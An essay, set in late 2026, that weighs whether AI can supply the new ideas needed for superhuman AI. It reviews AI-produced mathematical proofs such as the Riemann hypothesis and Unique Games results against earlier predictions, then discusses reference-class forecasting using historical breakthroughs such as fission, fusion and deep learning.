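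## Can current AI systems come up with the new ideas themselves?

If superhuman AI needs ideas that nobody has yet, AI might be able to find them. Benson-Tilsen doubted this in the 2025 debate, predicting that in the next few years language models probably wouldn't come up with many concepts as interesting as those mathematicians devise, do insightful science on their own, or match their 2025 performance with 300 times less training data. By December 2026, only about a year and a half later, any of these predictions could already have been proved wrong, but it was too early to confirm them.

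### From Erdős's list to the Riemann hypothesis

At first, the prediction about mathematical concepts seemed likely to hold. Early in 2026, a high-school student asked Martin Hairer, a winner of mathematics' most prestigious prize, the Fields Medal, whether AI would soon make mathematicians useless. Hairer thought mathematics was quite safe, and he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept" (The Indian Express, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026).

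Many of AI's early successes were on problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. There are hundreds, some famous and some barely studied, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists them online. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, though in some cases people had rediscovered an old solution. By early 2026, the AI systems Aristotle and Aletheia were also solving problems on the list.

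In May 2026 OpenAI used AI to disprove one of Erdős's better-known conjectures. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that, for points on a flat surface, the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The AI found arrangements with more such pairs than this allows. A week later, people adapted the proof's main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

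OpenAI followed this at the start of August with ten results from an internal version of its Astra model. Willison (2026) notes that the main question in each case had seen no progress for at least a decade, and that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. The computing was cheap. OpenAI's statement, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, put the cost of finding the solutions at roughly $2,000 at the prices customers pay. (Willison took this to be the cost of each one.)

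In September an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations for flowing fluids, in 88 hours. The problem is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, very hard math questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. People dispute how much of the solution the model came up with itself. A mathematician who had been working on the problem with someone from Anthropic raised the possibility that the model had used unpublished results of his. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI denies this.

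On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt, which told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was "open". Each solution took an average of about three hours of the computing that paying customers can buy. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 6% of the problems the model tried.

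A low success rate makes the solutions harder to interpret, though no less impressive. If 6% of important open problems can be solved with known methods, a model that could only apply those methods tirelessly might produce a very similar release. The unsolved problems would help to show whether the model had done more than that, but OpenAI has not identified them, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026).

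The Riemann hypothesis is different because people had singled it out long before AI could attempt it. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that until then one could reasonably ask whether the famous problems AI had solved were just ones that turned out to be easy for AI. He said that for thirty years a proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been the one mathematical result people named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. On December 4, OpenAI published a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question in topology, the study of shapes.

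In early December, djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been solved in the previous six months. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, and at least 70 times the average rate over those years. The previous record for a single year was four.

Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of people's results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found nearly the same share, 21%, in OpenAI's October release. These figures don't support the suspicion that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, where a computer can try a great many candidates and needs only one that works.

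### What was new in the proofs

A list of solved problems doesn't show how much invention each solution required. One of the most celebrated results of October, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, seems to have taken fairly little. The Riemann hypothesis is that every nontrivial zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2. These zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. OpenAI's model proved the weaker statement that no zero has a real part above 7/8.

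The predicted number of primes below *x* is off by at most about *x* raised to the largest real part that a zero can have. For *x* = 10^16, an exponent of 7/8 allows an error of around 10^14, while 1/2 allows only around 10^8. Before October, mathematicians couldn't prove any fixed exponent below 1.

Nobody had expected this result, but experts recognised most of the parts. Leech and colleagues rate its originality as "nothing much", with a question mark. The paper introduces a new sieve, a tool for estimating how many numbers remain after certain multiples are removed, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Jonathan Keating of Oxford saw in it many ideas that people had played with but had perhaps lacked the courage, foresight or mental capacity to combine, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

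This is almost exactly what Demski's argument requires. Another example appears in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick of replacing one kind of geometric object with another from a distant field. He found that OpenAI's model had used it in two solutions that "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative.

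The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture required more invention. The conjecture concerns a colouring puzzle in which each rule links two points, and the colour of either point determines the colour of the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, it is easy to find by colouring one point, following the rules from there, and starting again with a different first colour if they clash. The puzzle is much harder when even the best colouring breaks a few rules. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle where some colouring obeys 99% of the rules from one where no colouring obeys more than 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

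Mathematicians prove a problem NP-hard by translating every instance of some other hard problem into it. Here the translation must also keep the two kinds of puzzle far apart, so that solvable instances become puzzles where 99% is possible and unsolvable ones become puzzles where at most 1% is. The statement of the conjecture doesn't suggest how to do this, so somebody has to invent the translation. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said OpenAI's proof uses a completely new construction. The proof also has a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The result implies that, for many practical optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is NP-hard.

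The proof of the Riemann hypothesis also starts from an old idea. Mathematicians already had a proof of a related statement in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. In one version of that proof, Sergei Stepanov built a function that has a zero of high multiplicity at every point he wanted to count. For example, the function *x*² has a zero of multiplicity two at *x* = 0, because its slope is also zero there. A function of limited complexity can have only so many zeros, counted with multiplicity, so there can't be too many of the points. But measuring multiplicity means taking derivatives, and there is no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number.

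In Alpöge's account, reported in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he and Claude combined two very different ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided them to the right case beyond it. This led them to try chains of theta lifts, operations that turn functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Each lift plays the role of one unit of multiplicity. Claude suggested using a chain of about √*X* lifts to study the primes up to *X*, or about a million lifts for primes up to a trillion. Alpöge thought this one line would make other mathematicians fall out of their chairs.

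The first version of the proof had 17 million lines of Lean. Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, cut it to 76,000 within five days. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then explained the central argument in 15 steps, which Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises. The proof builds mathematical objects that are highly divisible but also limited in size. These two properties are in tension. For example, a whole number that is divisible by 1,000 and smaller than 1,000 has to be zero.

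Keating's first impression was that this proof had "completely different ingredients" from the one in October. James Maynard, also at Oxford, thought it was too early to tell how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much came from existing techniques. In March, Terence Tao of UCLA had said that mathematicians were fairly sure a proof would take either a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas that nobody had linked before (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Rubinstein's account points to a new connection between the primes and the theory of elliptic curves.

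The December result in topology combines a new construction with existing ways of measuring shapes. OpenAI's model built four-dimensional spaces that can be deformed into the ordinary sphere by stretching and bending, but not if every deformation has to be smooth. To prove that two spaces don't match smoothly, mathematicians calculate a quantity that is the same for any two spaces that do, and show that it differs. The six papers do this in two ways, one based on Khovanov homology, which dates from the 1990s, and the other on gauge theory, which has its roots in physics, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*. Ciprian Manolescu, a topologist at Stanford, said that the disproof has new ideas and builds partly on his own work, 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reports.

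Claude's proof of Valiant's hypothesis, a 1979 conjecture about the limits of computation, may also show real originality. Amnon Shashua said that no human mathematician would have thought of using the tools Claude chose, according to Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*. Shashua runs a company that sells AI of this kind, so his praise deserves somewhat less weight, but Moshkovitz and Manolescu were judging work in their own specialities.

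By the end of 2026, AI had done more than recombine published methods. Several of its proofs contain constructions that experts in the area regard as new.

### Could a model invent the notion of a scheme?

All of these results answer questions that people had already stated precisely. Mathematicians also do what they call theory building, which means inventing concepts that let others ask questions nobody could have asked before. For example, "three taken from two" has no answer without negative numbers. Theory building is much closer to what Benson-Tilsen thinks AI is missing.

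Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, chose a harder example, asking whether a language model could "invent the notion of a scheme". Alexander Grothendieck and his colleagues developed schemes around 1960. Geometers had long studied the shapes that equations describe, such as the circle of *x*² + *y*² = 1. Schemes extend this to equations over any number system, including the whole numbers, so mathematicians can treat questions about whole numbers as questions about spaces. No famous conjecture called for schemes, and their value became clear from how much other people did with them over the following decades.

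Litt also asked whether a model could come up with a new technique, make an interesting definition or ask the right question. He admitted that the scheme is a very high bar, which he might not clear himself. He saw no part of research that was impossible for models in principle, but he said mathematicians rely on analogies and other non-rigorous thinking, and it was not yet clear how well models did this.

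Litt wrote this while admitting that he had underrated the models. In March 2025 he had bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers on its own as good as the best few of 2025, at a cost comparable to that of human experts. He offered three-to-one odds, which makes sense only if he was at least 75% sure of winning. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* quotes him as now expecting to lose. Judging by the evidence since then, models can come up with new techniques, but it is much less clear whether they can make definitions that other people want to use or ask the right questions.

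Problem-solving used to be a fairly good guide to theory building, because people who solved the hardest problems usually had to invent concepts along the way. In September 2026, a group of Fields medallists objected in an open letter that AI companies were treating problem-solving as the goal, when it is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, as Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reports. Litt had made a similar point in August with *The End of Mathematics* (2026), a story rather than a prediction, in which AI becomes reliably superhuman at mathematics but mathematical progress stalls.

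Even a very famous theorem may not need the theory that people expect. André Weil rebuilt the foundations of algebraic geometry in the 1940s, partly to prove the polynomial version of the Riemann hypothesis for curves. Stepanov's method, from 1969, proves the same result by elementary means. If mathematicians had found Stepanov's proof first, they would have had the theorem without Weil's theory. AI's proof of the full hypothesis descends from Stepanov's method, so it could be another ingenious way to avoid needing a theory that nobody has built.

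Early in 2026, a commenter under the debate asked Benson-Tilsen whether AI's solutions to open problems had changed his mind, citing two of Erdős's problems and an inequality in geometry that AI had helped to find and prove. He answered "very little / hard to evaluate". He wrote that proving something new is a far broader category than thinking of a concept that mathematicians find interesting. He had earlier dismissed AlphaEvolve on similar grounds. He expected large gains wherever there was "algebraicness to chew through", meaning wherever enough formal manipulation gets results.

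The reply was reasonable when the examples were small and few, but it is much harder to defend for the record up to December. A model that only did algebra mechanically would be unlikely to invent the translation in the Unique Games proof, since an enormous number of translations are possible and almost all are useless. Benson-Tilsen could answer that a machine with enough computing power can find a good construction without forming concepts as people do. But then he would need to explain why the same machine could not find the missing ideas about intelligence, at least those that are testable constructions.

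He wrote that he would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began taking lots of concepts directly from the models' reasoning and using them in further theory. There are early signs of something like this. People reused the unit-distance technique within a week, and the company Axiom Math extended the Riemann proof to a wider family of functions nine days after Alpöge's announcement. So far, though, people have taken over methods of proof, which is less than the "lots of concepts" he described. Mathematicians will need months or years to find out whether the long proofs contain objects worth studying for their own sake.

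His test also has a loophole, because he added that he might not be astonished even if an AI passed it. He thought AI might be able to produce such concepts without much progress towards general intelligence. That could be true, but if even passing the test might not count, opponents of the missing-theory view have little evidence they could offer him. His first prediction hasn't clearly failed, but it hasn't held up comfortably either.

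### Science, data and unfamiliar games

The prediction about insightful science has held up better. Even in mathematics, people chose the 4,000 problems in OpenAI's October release, and Alpöge steered Claude towards the Riemann proof until near the end. The blogger dynomight (2026) put the personal gain from AI at only about 50% in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*. AI could often do hours of work in minutes, but it was still bad at other parts of mathematics, which runs from thinking of theorems to making the result clear.

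Outside mathematics, AI's record is more mixed. Anthropic spent $100,000 on computing to have Claude look for weaknesses in cryptography, and Claude found some. In physics, Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the pieces of words that language models process) without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity. The article places the sciences on a scale from deduction to experiment and argues that AI is strongest at the deductive end. That pattern fits the evidence so far, although one failed attempt at one of the hardest problems in physics proves little.

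The prediction about training data looks the safest. The BabyLM entrants who matched GPT-2 trained their models on at most 100 million words, about a seventieth of GPT-2's training data, which shows that a weak model can be trained on far less. Demski also suggested that today's models are a bit like a parrot trained on the whole internet. He argued that larger models generally need less data to learn the same thing, so the poor efficiency that Benson-Tilsen complained of might be due to the models' size.

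For scale, Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens. A person who reads one 100,000-word book a week from the age of 15 to 40 gets through about 130 million words, or 170 million tokens. Benson-Tilsen gave several versions of his standard, and they differ a lot:

| Amount of training text | Tokens | Reduction from Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 300 times less | 50 billion | 300 |
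| 3,000 times less | 5 billion | 3,000 |
| Ten times a keen reader's books | 1.7 billion | About 9,000 |
| BabyLM, larger track | 130 million | Over 100,000 |

Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms bring a sixfold gain each year, which gives a rough idea of when a 300-fold saving in data might come. If all of that gain came from using less data, the saving would take 3.2 years. More likely, part of the gain comes from smaller models. If the two contribute equally, data needs fall by a factor of √6, or about 2.4, each year, and the saving takes 6.4 years. Counting from mid-2025, the saving would arrive between late 2028 and late 2031, assuming that nobody makes a special effort. Benson-Tilsen would therefore probably be right about the next few years even if no major idea were missing, so this prediction is a poor test of the missing-theory view.

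Demski's other evidence about learning was *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024). Another of its experiments trained a model only on the distances between a code-named city and various known cities. Without writing out any reasoning, the trained model could say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it. The ability was unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complicated patterns. Benson-Tilsen's objection that the models had only attached a new name to a concept they already had fits this case exactly, because the model already knew about Paris. An idea like the scheme would have to come without a ready-made concept.

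He also complained in the debate that models do badly on truly unfamiliar tasks. AI has changed the most on this point. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim by trying things. When the test came out in March 2026, people could solve all of the games, and the best AI models scored under 1%.

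By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, a result that the foundation verified and Mowshowitz reported. On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The software around Astra changed its score by about 30 points, but even the lower score is a large gain in eight months.

ARC-AGI-3 was meant to test whether AI can learn something it has never seen, and it is no longer an example of what AI can't do. But its games are small worlds that people designed so that other people could work them out fairly quickly. A player has to discover which familiar kind of rule applies, such as that a key opens a door, and seldom needs a concept that nobody has. AI's performance on these games therefore weakens the claim that AI can't cope with novelty, but it provides much less evidence that AI can come up with new theories.

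### From proofs to AI research

Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which would include making better AI. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that the ability to prove hard theorems doesn't carry over far beyond mathematics and coding, so AI could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. AI research lies somewhere in between, because its results can be measured, but the measurements are slow, expensive and noisy.

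The expense alone makes a great difference. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost of each October result very roughly at $100 to $1,000. At $1,000 each, the 4,000 attempts would have cost OpenAI $4 million, or about $11,000 for each problem on which it made progress. If testing an idea for improving AI took a $1 million training run and the success rate were the same, each success would cost $11 million, and 4,000 attempts would cost $4 billion. AI companies can afford some research on that scale, but they can't let a model try thousands of ideas overnight.

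The proof checker Lean accepts correct proofs and rejects faulty ones, but a noisy AI experiment may make a useless idea look successful by chance. Suppose a model tests 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are real improvements, and each test has an 80% chance of passing a real improvement and a 5% chance of passing a useless idea. About 58 ideas will pass, of which only 8 are real improvements. Repeating the test on those 58 leaves about 9, of which 6 or 7 are real improvements. The approach can therefore still work when tests take little enough compute to repeat. But repeats add to the compute needed for tests that already use a lot, and a researcher who seldom repeats tests will accept more useless ideas.

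The direct evidence on AI research is also less encouraging than the evidence from mathematics, since neither the models nor the human experts in TasteVal invented a new component. However, TasteVal did not test the internal model that produced OpenAI's October results.

The missing-theory view gives a stronger reason to expect that AI's success in mathematics won't carry over. A mathematical conjecture specifies exactly what would count as a solution. Benson-Tilsen thinks people don't yet understand even what they are referring to by "general intelligence", so nobody can state the problem as a conjecture and give it to a model. If so, someone would first have to build the theory, and theory building is the part of mathematics where AI has shown the least ability.

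AI companies can try to get round this by giving models measurable goals that stand in for intelligence. One good goal is learning from less data. "Match a named model on a fixed set of tests, using 300 times less text" is a precise problem, and anyone can check a proposed solution by training a model on the smaller amount. It is also hard to solve by accident, and Benson-Tilsen himself picked it as something that would not happen soon. A company could set its best models to work on it, much as OpenAI did with 4,000 mathematics problems, and test their ideas on small models first to limit the cost. A solution would shorten his timeline only somewhat, but unlike the mathematical results, it would show that AI can find new ideas about learning.

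## Which past breakthroughs is superhuman AI fairly compared with?

Nobody can count the ideas AI still lacks, so people on both sides also argue from history. Those who expect a long wait often cite fusion power, which physicists have been trying to build since the 1950s, while those who expect a short one can cite the atomic bomb, which came less than seven years after the discovery of nuclear fission. Both comparisons seem reasonable, but the wait for fusion power is already eleven times as long as the wait for the bomb.

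### Forecasting from similar cases

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky set out the method behind such comparisons in 1979. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells a story Kahneman used to explain it. Kahneman was on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. Each member wrote down how long the work would take, and the estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Somebody then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He recalled that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years. He thought this team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later. By then the education ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and Kahneman writes in McKinsey Quarterly that nobody ever used the textbook.

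The expert had forecast the same project twice. Kahneman and Tversky called the first forecast an inside view, because he based it on the details of the project, and the second an outside view, because he based it on the record of similar projects. Those similar projects are the reference class.

Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. The forecaster chooses a class of past projects that is large enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, finds the distribution of their results, and places the new project in it. The costs of rail projects, for example, had differed from the forecasts by 44.7% on average, and the forecasts were nearly always too low. A planner who knows this can correct an estimate without guessing what will go wrong.

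The method is a useful check on claims that a case is special. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, describe a strong tendency to treat every problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Superhuman AI may be unlike anything before it, but people make much the same claim about railway lines. Flyvbjerg acknowledges that a good reference class is harder to find for an unfamiliar technology, and that the outside view can miss outcomes more extreme than any precedent.

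When many teams pursue the same goal, the first success is also likely to come sooner than a typical team's success. Suppose each of 20 teams has a 5% chance of succeeding within three years. Each team will probably fail, but if their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 64%. A forecast based on how long typical projects take would therefore put the first success too late. But AI companies' chances are far from independent, because the companies use similar methods. If those methods lack a key idea, 20 companies may be hardly more likely to succeed than one.

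### One case, many classes

The logician John Venn noticed in the nineteenth century that a single case belongs to many classes, and that predictions based on different classes can contradict each other. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so these figures don't settle whether he should move there. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

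Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. That works if there are statistics on Englishmen with tuberculosis in Madeira. If there are only statistics on Englishmen there and on people with tuberculosis there, the rule gives no answer, because neither class lies inside the other. Narrowing the class also leaves fewer past cases. The narrowest class for superhuman AI has none, because it contains only superhuman AI.

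The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the problem of choosing a reference class remains even if a probability is a personal degree of belief and not a frequency. A theory that only requires beliefs to be consistent avoids the choice but gives no guidance about what to expect. Once beliefs must also respect the record, people have to decide which record. Hájek suggests accepting that probabilities are always relative to a condition. On this view, "the chance of superhuman AI by 2030" is incomplete until the speaker says what it is conditional on.

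Insurers can choose reference classes well enough in practice because they have many customers and can test which groupings predict best. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that large numbers of predictions ease the reference class problem in this way, although statistics alone can't solve it for an individual. The first arrival of superhuman AI is a single event, so forecasters can't test which groupings predict it best.

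In discussions of AI, "outside view" has also come to mean much more than Kahneman and Tversky intended. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo complained that he had heard people use the term for extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a crowd of experts, correcting for a suspected bias by feel, and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The other methods may be good, but the experiments that support reference classes don't support them, and Kokotajlo wanted people to drop the term and name the method they were using. He also separated reference classes from analogies, which have fewer cases and looser similarities, and by that standard nearly every historical comparison with superhuman AI is an analogy.

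Eliezer Yudkowsky had made a related complaint in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. The outside view did best in experiments on things like homework, where the new case closely resembled many earlier ones. Japanese students who expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, as they said they had with earlier essays. With self-improving AI, people disagree about which past cases are similar, a dispute Yudkowsky called "reference class tennis". One blogger had grouped it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have supposedly never come true. The economist Robin Hanson grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth, and he inferred that the next change might bring an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky himself would have chosen the origin of life and the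 start of human design.

For cases where no reference class looks natural, *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) suggests collecting predictions of events that the forecaster called unlike anything before, then counting how many came true and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied that if the class isn't obvious, people can't make one up and call the result an outside view. That seems too strict, because a rough frequency is better than none as long as people treat it as rough and still consider other evidence.

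### Ideas most people never have

Benson-Tilsen and Demski themselves briefly argued over which reference class to use. Benson-Tilsen said AGI needs the kind of ideas that most people never have, a lucky person has once in a lifetime, and only "an epochal genius" has several times. He argued that these ideas take deep familiarity with a problem and a long struggle, so a researcher with ten times as much free time won't have them ten times as often. He based this on the history of ideas and qualified it with "probably".

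How long a field waits for such an idea depends on how many people are working on the right question, as well as on how rarely any one person has the idea. Suppose one researcher in 1,000 has one over a 40-year career, or one per 40,000 years of work. A hundred people working on the right question would then need 400 years on average, and 10,000 people would need four. The rarity claim therefore supports a long timeline only if, as Benson-Tilsen also claims, hardly anyone is working on the right question.

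History also has many deep ideas that several people reached independently. Alonzo Church, Alan Turing and Emil Post each published an exact account of what it means to compute something in 1936. Backpropagation, which works out how to adjust every connection in a neural network to reduce its errors, had at least three inventors between the 1960s and the 1980s. Even when any one person is very unlikely to have an idea, someone can still be likely to find it soon once the field is ready.

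Demski asked what justified the choice of class. He observed that fields differ greatly in how much of their progress comes from large insights. In his experience, a programmer can usually make an algorithm 10 or 100 times faster by finding a few things to improve. Rocket engines must be harder, but he imagined that an engineer could improve them several times in a career without being a genius. He suggested three features that make progress easier:

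- People have not yet put much effort into optimising the thing. A program that experts have already tuned thoroughly is hard to speed up, and he didn't think language models were near that point.
- Supporting technology keeps improving. Digital cameras get better whenever their electronic components do.
- Feedback is quick, which Demski thought was true of work on AI capabilities but much less so of AI safety.

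These are sensible features to ask about, but they predict how fast something improves, and Benson-Tilsen doubts that AI is improving in the direction that matters. Demski asked on what basis Benson-Tilsen excluded recent AI progress, the most obvious reference class, and said this question might be equivalent to the whole debate. If progress in linguistics had nothing to do with physics, its speed would not help predict when physicists will solve their problems. Demski added that this would change if linguists became excited about physics and started trying hard to solve it.

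Benson-Tilsen gave a reason for excluding it. Demski had compared AI's abilities to water rising behind a dam, under an inch deep for years and now several feet. Benson-Tilsen replied that the water came from a second dam upstream, which people had just opened completely. He meant that language models had improved so quickly because they were absorbing the huge store of human writing, which companies could do only once. Demski thought plenty of that water was still on its way and might burst another dam by letting AI combine research findings automatically.

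The reply was a fair reason for caution in 2025, but it is somewhat weaker now. AI kept improving rapidly for the next year and a half, partly by practising on problems with checkable answers, which doesn't use up human writing. Recent AI progress should therefore be one of the comparisons, but not the only one, because a forecaster who uses it alone assumes that superhuman AI needs no different kind of idea.

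### How long some past breakthroughs took

The older cases people bring up fall roughly into four groups. In the first, people had the ideas but lacked the resources. In the second, they understood the theory and needed a large project to put it into practice. In the third, they understood the theory but still struggled for decades. In the fourth, they needed a new theory first.

| Breakthrough | Start | Finish | Wait |
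|---|---|---|---|
| Deep neural networks | 1989: networks learn to read digits | 2012: victory in an image-recognition contest | 23 years |
| Atomic bomb | December 1938: discovery of fission | July 1945: first test | 6.6 years |
| Moon landing | May 1961: Kennedy sets the goal | July 1969: Apollo 11 | 8.2 years |
| Fusion power | November 1952: first full hydrogen bomb test | No power station yet | 74 years so far |
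| Stored-program computer | 1936: Turing's universal machine | 1948: first program runs | 12 years |
| Structure of DNA | 1944: evidence that genes consist of DNA | 1953: double helix | 9 years |

#### Ideas waiting for machines

Neural networks are the best historical case for the claim that existing ideas can be enough. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, points out that most of the necessary algorithms were decades old when the networks succeeded. By 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues had used backpropagation to train convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. In 2012 a larger, deeper convolutional network won the ImageNet contest, in which programs identify the objects in photographs. Its error rate was about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up.

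Computing power and data had been the main things missing. Training a neural network is largely a matter of multiplying big tables of numbers, and ordinary processors were slow at this because they had to keep fetching the numbers from memory. Graphics chips, developed for video games, were much faster. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) puts the speed-up at a factor of 50 or more. If processors double in speed every two years, a 50-fold speed-up would otherwise take about 11 years.

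Researchers' doubts also held the field back. According to *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024), they had long believed that networks with many layers were too hard to train. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert had proved that shallow networks couldn't do certain complex tasks, and two generations of researchers largely stayed away from the field. The old ideas were nearly enough, but the winners of 2012 also needed a few newer tricks to make training work.

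This case supports Demski's view that neglected ideas are valuable, but it weakens his argument about the date. The main ideas already existed in 1989, yet the breakthrough came 23 years later. Faster programming would not have shortened the wait much, because the shortage was of machines. That shortage could recur. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) explains that today's chips suit backpropagation so well partly because they are built for multiplying large tables, and that learning rules closer to the brain's use these chips poorly. Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, a design for computer vision that runs reasonably on ordinary processors but very slowly on specialised chips. Even if AI could write perfect code in an afternoon, the most promising neglected idea might need a chip that nobody makes. When Hooker wrote, a new generation of chip took two to three years and $30–80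 million to produce.

The delay was far longer for Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a general-purpose programmable computer he designed in 1837. He never built it, partly because he couldn't get components made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered its main principles about a century later, when they had electrical components.

#### Theory followed by a large project

The Manhattan Project is the most favourable precedent for a short timeline. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in December 1938 that neutrons can split uranium. Within a few months, physicists found that each split releases more than one neutron, which makes a chain reaction possible. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated how much of the rare isotope uranium-235 a bomb would need. Their answer, about a pound, was far too low, but an aircraft could carry even the correct amount. The American government then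 spent about $2 billion and employed over 100,000 people. It funded several methods of making bomb material at the same time because nobody knew which would work.

The physics behind Apollo was even older. Newton's laws describe the route to the Moon, and in 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the equation for how much fuel a rocket needs. When President Kennedy announced the goal of landing on the Moon, the United States had 15 minutes of experience with human spaceflight. But engineers knew what they had to build, and could calculate whether a proposed rocket was powerful enough before they built it.

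AI companies resemble these projects in their money, their urgency and their willingness to try several approaches. They resemble them less on the point that matters most to Benson-Tilsen, which is proof of concept. The physicists of 1940 had the kind he asks for, and could say what work remained and roughly how much. Demski could reply that a machine that converses, writes software and proves theorems is a better proof of concept than the detection of a few neutrons. But nobody can yet estimate what superhuman AI requires, even to within a factor of 50, as Frisch and Peierls did for the bomb.

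#### Fusion

Fusion shows that a correct theory does not guarantee a working technology soon afterward. Physicists knew by the late 1930s that stars shine by fusing hydrogen, and the United States set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to control fusion within two decades. Getting power from fusion means holding a gas at around 100 million degrees for long enough, and the gas kept escaping the magnetic fields meant to confine it, in ways nobody had foreseen. In December 2022 an American laboratory got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but running the lasers took about 300 megajoules from the grid.

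A person who sees no remaining obstacle can therefore be wrong by half a century, even with the theory, the money and a working bomb. This weakens the view that AI "just needs" one or two more things. But fusion differs from AI on one of Demski's features. An AI company can test an idea on a small model in a day, while the partners in ITER, an international fusion reactor, signed their agreement in 2006 and don't plan to begin research with it until the 2030s. Governments also spent less on fusion than its advocates had said it would take, so the long wait reflects funding as well as difficulty.

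Yet Demski's features would not have separated fusion from fission very well in advance. In the early 1950s fusion was a new field with improving equipment and small machines that gave quick results. Experiments became slow after the small machines had failed. AI experiments would become slow too if progress came to depend on training runs that cost billions of dollars and take a year.

#### Theory that had to come first

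Benson-Tilsen's view of AI best fits the cases in which people lacked a basic concept. Turing's 1936 paper described a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation given the right instructions. Before that, it was natural to think each kind of calculation needed its own kind of machine. Twelve years after the paper, a computer in Manchester became the first to run a program stored in its own electronic memory.

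Even here, engineers may not have strictly needed the theory. Babbage had designed a general-purpose machine a century earlier, and the German engineer Konrad Zuse finished a working programmable computer in 1941 without having read Turing. The theory explained why such machines were so powerful, and it influenced some of the designers of later ones.

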